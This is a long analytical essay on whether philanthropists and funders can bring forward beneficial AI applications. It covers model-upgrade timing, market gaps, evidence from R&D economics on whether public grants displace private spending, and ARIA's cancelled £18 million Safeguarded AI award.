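Software teams aren't usually stuck with the model they started with. If a team can adopt each new model as it comes, and the models improve smoothly, its speed at month t is 2^(t/4) times today's. Adding up its work from the start to month t gives

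(4 / ln 2) × (2^(t/4) − 1)

months' worth of work at today's speed. This reaches 12 at month 6.5. A team that upgrades and starts now therefore finishes well before one that waits.

The table compares these cases with a rival who starts six months later.

| Start | Model used | Finish |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Today's model throughout | Month 12 |
| After 4.2 months | The model available then | Month 10 |
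| After 6 months | The model available then | Month 10.2 |
| Now | Each new model as it comes | Month 6.5 |
| After 6 months | Each new model as it comes | Month 9.2 |

If neither team can upgrade, the rival wins by almost two months, and the first team gains only practice from starting early. If both can upgrade, the first team starts six months ahead but finishes only 2.7 months ahead, because the rival needs just 3.2 months for work that took the first team 6.5. If the rival's tool would have existed anyway, the first team has brought the application forward by 2.7 months.

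Once a general model could do the task unaided, a team would gain little by finishing its own tool. If such a model came out in month 8, the team that started now and upgraded would have had the only working tool for six weeks, and every other team in the table would still be building.

The argument for waiting is therefore strong for work tied to one model, such as prompts tuned to its quirks, and much weaker for work that can use new models as they arrive. Real projects fall between the two. The calculation assumes that a team can switch models without extra work and keep everything it has done, but in practice engineers have to retest the tool with each new model and discard some of their work, as Anthropic did with its fix for Sonnet 4.5. Teams with short projects are safer in either case, and Forethought cites the rapid change in AI systems as a reason to aim for accelerations that bring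 benefits soon.

### Work that does not speed up

Better models also speed up only part of the job, while the calculation assumes they speed up all of it. If a trial has to follow patients for six months, designing the drug with a better model won't shorten it. Officials will want to see a tool work on real cases before they trust and rely on it, and they have to wait for those cases to come up. The Joint Research Centre's camera-review software, for example, needed long tests with inspectors. Collecting human judgements takes as long as people need to make them, for instance when retired negotiators grade hundreds of proposed compromises.

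Suppose that four months of the twelve-month job are spent collecting such judgements, and only the other eight months, which are software work, speed up. If both teams collect the judgements first and upgrade their models as they go, the first team finishes at month 7.0 and the rival who starts six months later finishes at month 11.3. The first team keeps about 4.2 months of its head start, compared with 2.7 when everything speeds up. The faster the software work becomes, the more of its head start the first team keeps. If the software work took no time, the rival would still need four months to collect the judgements and would finish the full six months behind.

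The order of the work also matters. If the teams write the software before collecting the judgements, the first team finishes at month 9.0 instead of 7.0, because it does its programming while programming is still slow. A team that expects rapid progress should start with the work that depends on people and leave the coding for later where it can. Often it can't, because inspectors need to have the tool before anyone can test how they use it.

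A head start in slow work isn't completely safe either. A rival may be able to buy or copy the judgements. Better models may need fewer of them, or may do the grading themselves, although Forethought warns that errors in the AI graders could then compound with each round of training. In medicine, a better model can't shorten a trial, but it might help a later team pick a drug that succeeds in its first trial while the earlier team's drugs keep failing. The company that releases the next general model may not have to win the officials' trust from scratch, because many of them will already be using its current model every day.

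## The view that there is still room to speed things up

In their Forethought paper, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept much of both objections. They grant that markets will usually produce a valuable application soon after it becomes feasible, and that it is hard to imagine moving an important one forward by decades. They expect an actor might speed up the most obviously profitable or fashionable applications by only a few weeks or months. But markets have gaps and need time to work. They think a speed-up of many months or even years may be possible for an application that pays badly, is hard to envision or faces some other obstacle.

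They don't derive these estimates from past cases. The argument therefore depends on why a useful application would go unbuilt for that long.

### More openings than teams

The most general reason for this view is that money and talent are pouring into AI. If investors had already taken every good opportunity, newcomers would find nothing worth doing and would stop coming. Since they keep coming, there must still be more opportunities than people taking them, so a funder or builder who adds money or labour to an application should be able to speed it up.

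A simple queue shows how much time this could save. Suppose 50 useful applications are waiting for a team, the most profitable first, and one team becomes free every two weeks. The first application starts today, the fifth in 8 weeks and the fiftieth in 98 weeks. A funder who brings in a team from outside the field saves 8 weeks by putting it on the fifth application and almost two years by putting it on the fiftieth. The same shortage of teams can produce both of Forethought's estimates.

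The result changes if the funder hires the team that was about to start on the first application. The fiftieth still starts 98 weeks early, but the other 49 each start two weeks late, which also adds up to 98 weeks. The funder has only changed the order, so AI applications don't start any sooner on average. That can still be worthwhile, since a tool for nuclear inspectors may matter more than 49 sales assistants.

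So it matters whether money or teams are scarce. In January 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, invited proposals for projects to prepare the world for advanced AI. IFP noted that the OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to AI resilience and curing diseases, and said that philanthropies and officials were asking for ideas on how to direct the new money. EA Funds, a grantmaker, launched a fund for work on transformative AI, betting that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations. If they are right, starting a capable new team adds more than giving another million dollars.

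Other evidence suggests a shortage of money. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* reports that more than 400 people and organisations answered a call for policy projects, some of which include prototypes. They competed for $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. But applying is much easier than carrying out a project, so the number of applications is a poor guide to the number of capable teams.

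Forethought also generalizes too quickly from AI as a whole to "any given application". Investors may keep arriving because there is room in robotics, even if coding assistants are already crowded.

### Benefits that a builder cannot sell

Companies have little reason to build an application if they can't charge most of the people who benefit. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and people who don't pay are hard to exclude. Protection from a pandemic is close to a public good. IFP's call suggests a clearinghouse for signs of biological attacks. Someone planning an attack might leave weak traces with a DNA supplier, an equipment seller and an AI company, none alarming enough alone to justify calling the police. A non-profit could make everyone safer by combining these traces, but no single company would earn much by building the clearinghouse.

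Commercial incentives sometimes discourage improvements. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, sought AI tools for forecasting and sound reasoning. In its *Request for Proposals*, it predicted that AI companies would reduce invented facts without outside pressure, but that subtler errors could remain because they don't hurt sales. Mild flattery may even make users happier. A good public test for flattery is therefore less likely to duplicate what the companies would do anyway.

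Other applications have users with small budgets. Coefficient Giving particularly wanted to help lawmakers and senior officials, who may have to make decisions about AI under time pressure. A better decision could help millions of people, but a legislator's office can't pay for a tool in proportion to that benefit.

A rough calculation shows how long such applications might wait. Suppose an application costs C to build today, a company could earn only R from it, and AI halves the cost every H months. If a company builds it as soon as it would break even, the wait is

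H × log₂(C/R)

months. A philanthropist who pays for it today saves that time. For an application that costs $5 million today, the formula gives:

| Expected revenue | Cost halves every 12 months | Cost halves every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 16 months | 5 months |
| $200,000 | 56 months | 19 months |

These rates are illustrative, but they show why a speed-up could plausibly be months or a few years, but not decades. Even if costs halved only once a year, they would have to start at about a million times revenue for the wait to last twenty years. Faster AI progress shrinks the possible speed-up in proportion.

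The formula leaves out governments, which pay for many public goods. IFP says that its proposal for funding independent research labs inspired a billion-dollar programme at the US National Science Foundation. If a government would have paid for an application six months later, a philanthropist brings it forward by at most six months. The formula also leaves out running costs. An application that can't earn back its construction cost may not earn enough for maintenance either, so the philanthropist may have to keep paying.

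### Models that are ahead of products

A model can often do a task before anyone has built a good product around it. In its article on epistemic tools, Forethought is "pretty confident" that a number of very useful tools only need someone to build them.

This is more direct evidence of room to speed things up than the growth of the AI industry, because it concerns a particular kind of tool. But it is still the impression of people who want more such tools, and the article doesn't describe a trial in which someone built one and people used it.

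According to Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort*, working prototypes of AI for democracy already exist but are stuck between the idea and lasting impact. If so, the way to speed things up is to find users for these prototypes and pay for their upkeep, rather than to fund new ones.

Forecasting is a similar case. Coefficient Giving thought that AI systems were close to matching the pooled forecasts of non-experts and might match the best human forecasters before 2030, even without special training. A funder who believes that has less reason to pay for accuracy alone. Coefficient Giving also wanted tools that connect forecasts to decisions. One would break a vague question, such as a policy's overall effect, into smaller questions that someone can forecast. Another would explain the reasoning behind a forecast, because a good track record often isn't enough to convince decision-makers.

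People may not use what AI can already do because nobody has built a good tool, or because they wouldn't use one if they had it. Surveys of how many firms use AI don't show which reason applies, since they count both a firm that can't find a suitable tool and a firm whose lawyers forbid it as non-users. A builder could learn more from a trial that gives ten government offices a finished tool and free training, then checks who still uses it after three months. If most do, the missing tool was the problem. If the offices like the tool but their security rules forbid it, the next builder will fail for the same reason.

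Money or effort can remove some obstacles. A proposal published by IFP concerned the records of failed drugs, which could help train AI but are held in company and government files. In January 2026 a philanthropic fund based on the proposal announced that it would buy such technical documents from companies. The obstacle was access to the records, which a funder could try to buy but better software could not provide.

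Trust is harder to build with money. Forethought observes that people adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that many others use. Where adoption is the main obstacle, it recommends getting early versions into use even if they aren't very good yet, because users become familiar with them and report problems. But a mediocre tool could win people's trust first and keep better ones out, so speeding up the first version would delay a good one. Forethought replies that some tool will be first in any case. That is a fair answer if the early tool is at least as good as the one that would otherwise have come first, but a tool built in a hurry may be worse.

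### Applications that are hard to imagine

Coefficient Giving's list of ideas includes a tool that reads an argument and suggests bets the two sides could make. Few customers are asking for one. Companies find it easier to compete over needs that customers already express, so an unusual application could go unbuilt for a long time even if it would be cheap to build.

But a funder also has to come up with the application. Coefficient Giving said it wouldn't be surprised if some of its best grants for sound reasoning went to ideas that weren't on its list. In 2025, someone who had started recruiting builders into the field full-time asked online what all the recommended datasets were supposed to be for. The recruiter saw few, if any, existing applications that deserved wholehearted support.

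IFP tries to solve this by paying for ideas. It offers $1,000 for an idea that somebody else turns into a published plan and $10,000 for writing a plan. People who pitch have to explain why the market won't solve the problem fast enough by itself. One of IFP's advisers co-founded OpenAI and may know better than most philanthropists what AI companies intend to build.

The call is meant to extend IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection that began with 16 proposals. Between the call's opening and September 2026, the collection gained one more, on delivering drugs to the right cells. Others may be on their way, since IFP expects a plan to take 8 to 14 weeks after it accepts a pitch. Still, the slow start suggests that useful, neglected projects that are ready to fund are harder to find than "more openings than teams" implies.

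### Why one actor can speed things up alone

Forethought recommends speeding up good applications over slowing down dangerous ones, partly because speeding things up causes less conflict. Many people are working hard to advance powerful technologies, and delays have real downsides, so anyone who tries to slow these technologies down meets opposition. Almost everybody can support a beneficial application, even people with different priorities.

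The other reason is that a technology arrives as soon as one team succeeds. An actor who wants it sooner therefore needs only one faster team, while delaying it means holding back every team that would otherwise finish in the meantime. Forethought adds that if one investor gives up, another may step in.

In the patent-race model, a small speed-up and a small delay are equally hard to achieve. Adding a tenth team shortens the expected wait by about eight days, and persuading one of ten teams to stop lengthens it by the same amount. But a large delay is harder to achieve than a large speed-up. Suppose four teams are at work and the expected wait is six months. A rich funder can halve the wait by paying for four more teams, and needs nobody's permission. Doubling it requires two of the four teams to stop when both want to continue.

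The contrast has limits. If another investor steps in when one leaves, an investor may also leave when the actor steps in, so market reactions weaken both strategies. Some companies can delay an application on their own because they control something it needs. OpenAI came close to doing this when it gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models.

A tool that one party can build alone may also need other parties' cooperation to be useful. One government can pay for software that verifies compliance with a treaty, but the software is of little use until the other parties accept its findings.

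People may also disagree about whether an application is beneficial. Forethought warns that tools for coordination could help a small group take power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make extortion easier. Coefficient Giving considered whether its forecasting grants might speed up AI in general. It judged the net effect more likely to be positive, partly because the grants were modest, and it tried to avoid rewarding work on agentic or deceptive abilities. Other funders could reasonably have judged differently. If nine of ten funders think a tool is too dangerous and the tenth builds it, the tenth has decided for all of them, so being able to act without agreement is an advantage only if the funder who acts is right about the tool.

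### How many people should work on it

Forethought says 30 per cent and the online commenter says 5 per cent mostly because they disagree about where people are needed. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that someone who improves these applications can direct far more machine labour than they could match with their own work. They also think many people can contribute at once, whereas people in politics often compete for a few positions of influence. Once such applications become very important, they think more than half of those working on existential risk could reasonably work on related projects.

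The commenter thought much of the useful work needs few people. Researchers keep most of their old notes and drafts anyway, so they could share them as training data when it is needed. Contractors could build the interfaces. One author replied that hiring contractors is a tactical question, and that an application can still be a priority even if the best way to help is to spend a lot of money.

Both points can be true, because an application might deserve a large share of a field's money but a small share of its people. The commenter was also unsure how much they disagreed, since both wanted people to prepare for automated safety research. Neither estimate shows how quickly the value of adding another person falls. The first 5 per cent of people might take nearly all the good projects or might open up work for many others, and the right number of people depends heavily on which happens.

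### Who has acted on this view

Several funders have paid for this kind of work since Forethought's paper came out, mostly in small amounts. The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks in the summer and autumn of 2025 to try out tools for coordination and for finding out what is true. Someone apparently from the foundation later replied on Forethought's newsletter that people were continuing several of the projects, in several cases with its support, but that further fellowships were uncertain. The foundation also set aside about $200,000 in prizes for a 2026 competition, *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs*, on using AI to build trustworthy bodies of knowledge.

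Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers office space and computing power as well as grants, with a deadline of 31 October 2026. That could help a small team that has an idea but can't afford to run large models. In an earlier call on automating research and forecasting, the institute favoured quick prototypes and open-source tools, which other teams can build on.

Coefficient Giving had planned to spend much more, about $8 million to $10 million, on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning. It stopped taking applications in February 2026, then announced that it was closing its Forecasting Fund and expected to support fewer projects than planned. It still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. Its newer call for $10 million to $30 million, on AI and wellbeing with a focus on poorer countries, supports research, policy and implementation but isn't meant for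 developing new AI tools, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* explains that projects using AI directly in health, education or farming can get money from its regular programmes, so the call's limits don't mean it thinks these countries have all the tools they need.

These programmes show that funders found projects they wanted to support, but not that the projects arrived sooner. IFP's list of results has the same weakness, because it doesn't separate the results that IFP caused from those that would have happened anyway. One proposal's author has received grants to explore founding a non-profit that would remove a common class of security flaws from widely used open-source software. IFP also says that many authors are "continuing to build their solutions", but some of that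 work might have continued without the collection.

Coefficient Giving could learn more than most funders about whether its money makes AI applications arrive sooner. Its grantmakers already write down probabilities for how their grants will turn out, to test their own judgement. They could also estimate, for every application they receive, when the tool would exist without their funding. They could check the estimates for rejected projects by waiting to see whether and when somebody builds the tool, though nobody can check the estimates for the projects they fund.

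## How much private effort outside money displaces

A philanthropist who pays for a neglected tool can't see whether an investor drops a similar plan as a result. Economists have looked for such withdrawals for decades, mostly by studying government funding for industrial research. Some find a displacement coefficient near 1, meaning the outside money added almost nothing, while others find a negative coefficient, meaning it drew in private money.

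### Grants that replaced a company's own money

Under the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, US federal agencies with large research budgets must set aside part of those budgets for small companies. In *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, Wallsten (2000) found that SBIR grants displaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar and had no effect on employment.

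Companies that win grants tend to do a lot of research already, so simply comparing winners with other companies would mislead. In *The R&D Boondoggle*, an article for general readers, Wallsten explains that he used the size of agencies' SBIR budgets to separate the effect of the awards from the quality of the companies. Agencies have to spend their whole SBIR budget, so a company whose field belongs to an agency with a large budget wins more awards, for reasons that have little to do with its own prospects.

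His data covered 513 companies that applied between 1990 and 1992 for second-phase awards, which pay for development between the first research and a commercial product. But only publicly traded companies have to disclose their research spending, so the displacement result comes from only 81 of the 513. Each award was worth about $500,000 and reduced the company's own research spending by about $530,000.

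That estimate is less precise than "dollar for dollar" suggests. The test statistic Wallsten reports implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly $80,000 to $980,000 per award, or about $0.20 to $2 of private spending displaced per grant dollar. The data are good evidence that the grants displaced some private spending, but they leave the amount very uncertain.

Wallsten blames the way officials chose projects. The programme's rules required them to look for technical merit and commercial potential, which private investors also look for. Congress's auditors then surveyed only the winners and asked whether their products had sold. When the Defense Department's projects sold less than those of other agencies, the auditors wondered whether the department should emphasise commercial success more. An official judged this way does best by backing projects that would have gone ahead anyway. A foundation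 that has to show its donors a list of successful AI applications is under similar pressure.

Some companies had also come to rely on the programme. Of the 513 in the sample, 61 won more than ten awards each within three years. A company that expects several grants a year can plan its own research budget around them.

### Money that raises pay

Public money can fail to add research even if companies don't cut their budgets. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, points out that most research spending goes on salaries and that higher pay hardly increases the number of scientists. When the government spends more, much of the increase therefore goes to higher wages.

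Goolsbee tested this with US survey data on the pay of scientific workers. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, reports that federal research spending rose by 11 per cent as a share of the economy during the military build-up of 1980 to 1984. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this rise increased physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 per cent.

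Companies that received no federal money also had to pay the higher wages, so they could afford less research. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high. At 50 per cent, a programme that appears to have bought 150 extra hours of research bought only 100.

The number of scientists does grow eventually, but Romer shows how slowly the American education system responded. The number of bachelor's degrees in computer science rose in the mid-1980s, then fell back. In the 1990s it was about where it had been in the early 1980s, even though personal computers and the internet had arrived. Foreign students reacted faster. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that US universities awarded to noncitizens doubled from about 4,500 a year to 9,000, while the number for citizens rose only from about 8,000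 to 10,000.

Even a sudden, large increase in funding doesn't solve the problem quickly. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, doubled between 1998 and 2003, and Freeman and Van Reenen found that the job market for researchers had trouble adjusting.

A funder who wants an AI application within months therefore has to recruit from abroad or hire people away from other projects.

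Romer considered the reply that research also needs equipment, which suppliers can provide more of. He thought this mattered little because equipment made up only 5 to 7 per cent of university research spending. The reply is stronger for an AI project that spends half its budget on running models, if computing power is for sale. Romer also noted that a government that wants more equipment in use can subsidise it directly at much lower cost. Funders that give AI teams computing power or model credits, such as the Foresight Institute and OpenAI, already do something similar.

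### Grants that drew investors in

The strongest evidence against displacement comes from the same American programme that Wallsten studied. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) examines the programme's grants from the Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition and funded those above a cut-off. The rankings ran from 1995 to 2013, according to a report on the programme for the department (Howell 2019). The paper compares companies just above the cut-off with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. These companies are usually very similar, so a large difference in their later outcomes is probably due to the grant.

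*Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier version of the study, reports that an early-stage grant of $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. The winners also had more patents and revenue, and the losing applicants didn't seem to suffer.

The grants helped most where companies were short of money, and they seem to have worked by paying for a first prototype. Howell thinks the effect probably doesn't come from investors treating the grant as an official stamp of quality. Santoleri and co-authors tested the same question with a European scheme in which some companies received a quality stamp but no money, and those companies did no better afterwards.

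Howell's results fit fairly well with Wallsten's, though they appear to conflict. Wallsten studied second-phase awards, using spending data from companies listed on a stock exchange, while Howell's good results are for the smaller first-phase grants. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her own research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that the larger second-phase grants had no measurable effect apart from a slight increase in patents that others cite. Almost 40 per cent of first-phase winners didn't apply for the second phase, and she found signs that those that did were the weaker companies.

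Two other studies of the programme are also evidence against displacement, though their designs are weaker. *Evaluating the additionality and certification effects of research and innovation policy* (2011) followed American businesses founded in 2004 and found that those with SBIR grants spent more than four times as much on research as similar businesses without them. Josh Lerner, in *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (1996), found that grant winners grew significantly faster over ten years than matched companies. In both studies, the winners may have been better to begin with in ways the data didn't record. Romer makes this objection to Lerner's study, because officials picked the winners for their promise and Lerner picked the comparison companies afterwards.

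Howell's design largely avoids that problem, but it can't show what happened to venture capital overall. Suppose an investor has money for ten energy companies and picks a grant winner over a company that never applied for a grant. The winner's chances improve, but total investment in energy doesn't change. Howell checked whether the losing applicants, the most obvious companies to be passed over, lost investment, but the investor could have passed over almost any company.

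### Effects on whole fields and countries

Economists have to look beyond the companies that receive public money to find out whether it raises the total. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) did this for NIH grants, which mostly pay for academic research, in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. Quirks in the NIH's rules for reviewing proposals give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. The researchers linked specific grants to later patents held by private companies and found that an extra $10 million led to a net increase of 2.3 patents.

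A funder hopes for a net increase in patents, since it means the money didn't just move inventions from one company to another. But companies could have produced the extra patents while spending more, less, or the same on research, so the figure can't be turned into a displacement coefficient.

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, measured spending directly, using data on industries in the rich countries of the OECD and on companies in France. Governments may favour industries that are already doing well, which would make public money look more effective than it is, so they used predicted changes in defence research, because defence budgets depend heavily on wars and politics. A 10 per cent increase in government-financed research led companies in the same industry to spend 5 to 6 per cent more of their own money on research.

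How much that is in dollars depends on how much companies and the government were already spending. Suppose companies in an industry spend $80 million a year on research and the government spends $20 million. If the government adds $2 million, the companies add $4 million to $4.8 million, so the displacement coefficient is between −2 and −2.4. If the government instead spends $80 million and companies spend $20 million, an extra $8 million from the government comes with only $1 million to $1.2 million from companies, and the coefficient is about −0.14. If companies were spending nothing, a 5 or 6 per cent increase would add nothing, so a funder can learn very little from a percentage like this about an application that nobody else is working on.

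Goolsbee's point about wages also applies, since companies' research spending rises even if they only pay the same scientists more. But Moretti and colleagues found that the extra private research raised productivity, which higher salaries alone wouldn't do. They also found that government funding raised private research in the same industry in other countries, so companies weren't simply moving their laboratories to wherever the subsidies were.

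American states have had less success. Wilson, in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?*, used data from 1981 to 2004 to study state tax credits for research. A state that made research cheaper got a lot more of it, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. Each state's credit could appear to work even though the country as a whole gained almost no research. A fellowship for people who build forecasting tools could have the same effect if most of its fellows would otherwise have built them somewhere else.

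### Why the results differ

The evidence has long been split. In *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, David, Hall and Toole (1999) reviewed 33 sets of results from 35 years of research, a third of which found that public money displaced private money. They chose not to average the results because the studies covered different industries, countries and kinds of funding, and an average could hide cases of large displacement. Later research has more often found that subsidies increase private spending.

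Their review gives a simple model of how a company reacts to a grant. The company ranks its possible projects by expected return and works down the list until the next project would earn less than the money costs. Suppose it can borrow at 15 per cent and has five possible projects that cost $1 million each, with expected returns of 30, 24, 18, 12 and 6 per cent. It will do the first three. A $1 million grant for the fourth project would lead the company to do that one too, but the same grant for the best project would only replace $1 million of the company's own money, because it would have done that project anyway.

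If the company can't borrow and has only $1 million of its own, it can do only the best project. A grant for any of the five then lets it do two. This is why displacement should be small for start-ups that can't raise money and large for established companies, and why Howell found the biggest effects where money was scarcest.

Outside money displaces less private effort when the work is far from a product, because companies rarely pay for research with no obvious use. In one study that David and colleagues reviewed, Toole, a co-author of the review, found that publicly funded basic research led American drug companies to spend more of their own money, but only after six to eight years. A funder who wants an AI application this year can't count on that extra private spending.

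The review also found displacement more often in results for single companies or parts of companies (9 of 19) than in results for whole industries and countries (2 of 14). This may be because a grant to one company gives others ideas, which a study of the recipient alone will miss. A less encouraging possibility is that figures for whole countries include the higher wages that Goolsbee found, and so exaggerate the amount of extra work.

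Private research may fall more when a funder leaves than it rises when the funder arrives. Mansfield and Switzer interviewed research managers at 25 companies that worked on energy technology. According to David and colleagues, an extra dollar of government money led the companies to add 6 cents of their own over two years. When the government withdrew a dollar, the companies cut their own spending by 25 cents over two years and another 19 cents in the third. If these figures are taken literally, a programme that starts and then stops leaves private research lower than before. The sample is small and the answers came from interviews, but a foundation that plans to enter a field for two years should at least ask its grantees' other backers what they'll do when it leaves.

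### A gap that companies leave predictably

A funder who knows where companies underinvest can avoid most displacement by funding that work. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams found several kinds of evidence that companies put too little money into cancer drugs that need long trials. A trial of a drug for late-stage cancer is fairly short, because researchers soon learn whether patients live longer, but a trial of a drug that prevents cancer or treats it early can take many years. They also found that the value of the years of life lost to this underinvestment appears to be large.

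They give two possible reasons. One is that managers and investors may be impatient. The other is that patents last for a fixed time. Suppose a company has 20 years of protection from the day it files for a patent. If one drug's trial takes 5 years, the company can sell that drug without competition for 15. If another drug's trial takes 15 years, the company has only 5 left, even though the second drug may save more lives.

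AI applications seldom depend on patents in this way, but better models can shorten the time a builder has to earn money from one. Suppose a company expects a general model to replace its product in 30 months. A sales assistant that customers adopt within a month would have 29 months to earn back its cost, while a tool that an inspectorate tests for two years would have 6. The company has more reason to build the sales assistant, so a philanthropist who pays for the inspectors' tool is less likely to displace private effort. The tool may still not be worth building, because the same general model would replace it too.

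One remedy that Budish and colleagues analyse is letting trials measure something that changes sooner than survival. The equivalent for an AI application would be a test that predicts how useful a tool will be in practice, so that an agency can approve it after three months instead of two years. A funder who paid for such a test could attract companies, because the companies would have longer to earn their money back.

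### What carries over to AI applications

None of these studies measured displacement among AI applications, which differ enough from the fields studied to change the answer. Howell's energy start-ups had trouble raising money for a prototype, which might be a new kind of battery. A software team with good coding agents may be able to build a prototype in two weeks for a few thousand dollars. If so, a $150,000 grant removes a much smaller obstacle than it did in energy, and investors in AI might have invested without it.

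The grant could still matter where the costly part isn't the software. To show that its tool finds illicit nuclear purchases, a team needs real cases, security clearance and analysts with time to grade the results. Evidence that the tool works might persuade a ministry or an investor, as a working battery did.

The defence results are harder to apply to philanthropic grants. David and colleagues note that a government research contract can signal that the government will later buy the product, so companies invest partly to win those sales. A philanthropist who funds a negotiation tool usually doesn't plan to buy many copies. A foreign ministry interested in using the tool could send that signal, so a grant that involves one may attract more private effort than a larger grant that doesn't.

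The evidence on wages probably applies with more force, because charities have to compete with model developers for the same engineers.

Most of the studies also follow companies for several years, whereas many efforts to speed up an AI application would bring it forward by only months. Since investors need time to withdraw, displacement over the first six months could be much smaller than these studies suggest. But software companies can abandon a plan within a week of a competitor's announcement, which a drug company halfway through a trial is very unlikely to do.

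Observers can measure how fast competitors follow more easily than they can tell whether competitors withdraw. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by about four months. That estimate is for general models. A rival might copy an application faster, since it doesn't have to train a model from scratch, or more slowly if it lacks the data or the users' trust.

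The gap between a tool's launch and its first competitor's can be longer or shorter than the time the tool saved. If the gap is four months, the competitor may have copied the idea and would have taken a year without it, in which case the speed-up was a year. Or a third team may have been two months from launch and given up when the tool came out, in which case the speed-up was only two months. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the other teams were doing before the launch.

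A funder doesn't always need to know the coefficient precisely. In the race model, with teams that would each take two years on average, entering against a single rival saves 12 months if the rival carries on and nothing if it gives up. If the two are equally likely, the expected saving is 6 months. With nine rivals, an even chance that one of them gives up reduces the saving from about 8 days to about 4. Finding out how rivals would react is therefore worth a lot of effort when there is only one, and almost none when there are many.

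### How to measure displacement in AI

Wallsten proposed two ways to test a grant programme, and both would suit an AI funder. The more rigorous one, which he credits to the economist Adam Jaffe, is to randomly turn down a few proposals that the funder's staff wanted to support and randomly fund a few that they had rejected. The other is to publish the names of applicants who nearly won and see whether they find money elsewhere. If most do, the winners would probably have found it too.

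An AI funder could do this with its next call for proposals. It would rank the applicants, draw lots among those near the cut-off, and then check every three months whether each tool exists and how well it does on a fixed test. Comparing when the funded and unfunded tools arrived would show how much sooner the grants got those projects done. Wallsten thought political resistance would stop governments from running such experiments, since neither a programme's supporters nor its opponents want to risk being proved wrong, but a private foundation would face less of this resistance.

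But this design only covers people who applied for the grant, and a company that drops its plans because of the grant probably never applied. To catch that, the funder would have to randomise AI applications instead of teams. It could list 40 possible applications, such as a tool for checking customs records or one for summarising peace talks, and pair them so that the two in each pair look about equally attractive to investors. It would then toss a coin to decide which one in each pair to fund. For two years, researchers would count all the skilled work on each application, including work by people the funder had never heard of.

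Suppose the funder pays for 20 person-years of work on each application that it supports. At the end, those applications have received 50 person-years on average and the unfunded ones 36. The funding has added 14 person-years out of 20, so the displacement coefficient is

1 − (50 − 36)/20 = 0.3.

With 20 pairs, the 95 per cent interval for displacement would run from about −0.2 to 0.8 if the difference between the two applications in a pair typically varied by 20 person-years for reasons unrelated to the grant. That would rule out full displacement but not zero displacement. With 80 pairs, the interval would shrink to between about 0.1 and 0.5.

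The two applications in a pair also shouldn't compete for the same people. In the example, others withdrew 6 person-years from each funded application. If half of that work moved to the unfunded application in the same pair, the unfunded one would have 39 person-years instead of 36, and the coefficient would be 0.45. The researchers would have counted the same 3 person-years twice, once where people left and again where they arrived. They could detect this by interviewing everyone who joined or left a project about where they had come from or gone to. The interviews would also show what the displaced people did instead, which a funder needs to know to judge whether the displacement did any harm.

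## How long application-specific work lasts as models improve

Even without displacement, better general models may overtake application-specific work. In 2025 a British funding agency thought this so likely that it cancelled an £18 million award around the time applications closed.

### The award ARIA cancelled

The UK's government-sponsored Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which originally aimed to let powerful AI manage systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees of safety. In an April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, whose staff would further train a leading general model for four jobs. The model would help experts describe a system mathematically, reason correctly from that description, prove that a proposed action stayed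 within safety limits, and help train a controller that switched to a safer fallback whenever the proof failed.

ARIA paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027 and had to bring at least £3.6 million from other sources.

ARIA's second *Safeguarded AI* call (2025) also required applicants to measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did each job, then predict how the results would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI as well as their own work. Any funder of an AI application could ask for the same measurement and forecast.

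Before ARIA had picked a winner, the programme's director, David Dalrymple, came to expect that many of the capabilities would arrive soon by default. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, he said that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. Results had also exceeded expectations in tests by METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI can complete. He stressed that he was relying on a trend across four or five models. He therefore told colleagues that he would more likely than not choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

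In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million went into software tools instead. ARIA is paying for an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write, store and check mathematical models and proofs. Dalrymple expected such tools to become more valuable as models got better at using them.

Work under the cancelled award would have been at unusually high risk of being overtaken by newer general models. The winner might have had to found an organisation, appoint a board and build a secure facility before training anything. Its work would then have had to stay useful until the end of 2027, when the general model it started from would have been very old.

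### Whether the forecast came true

Dalrymple's decision shows what a well-informed funder expected to happen. It isn't evidence that it did happen.

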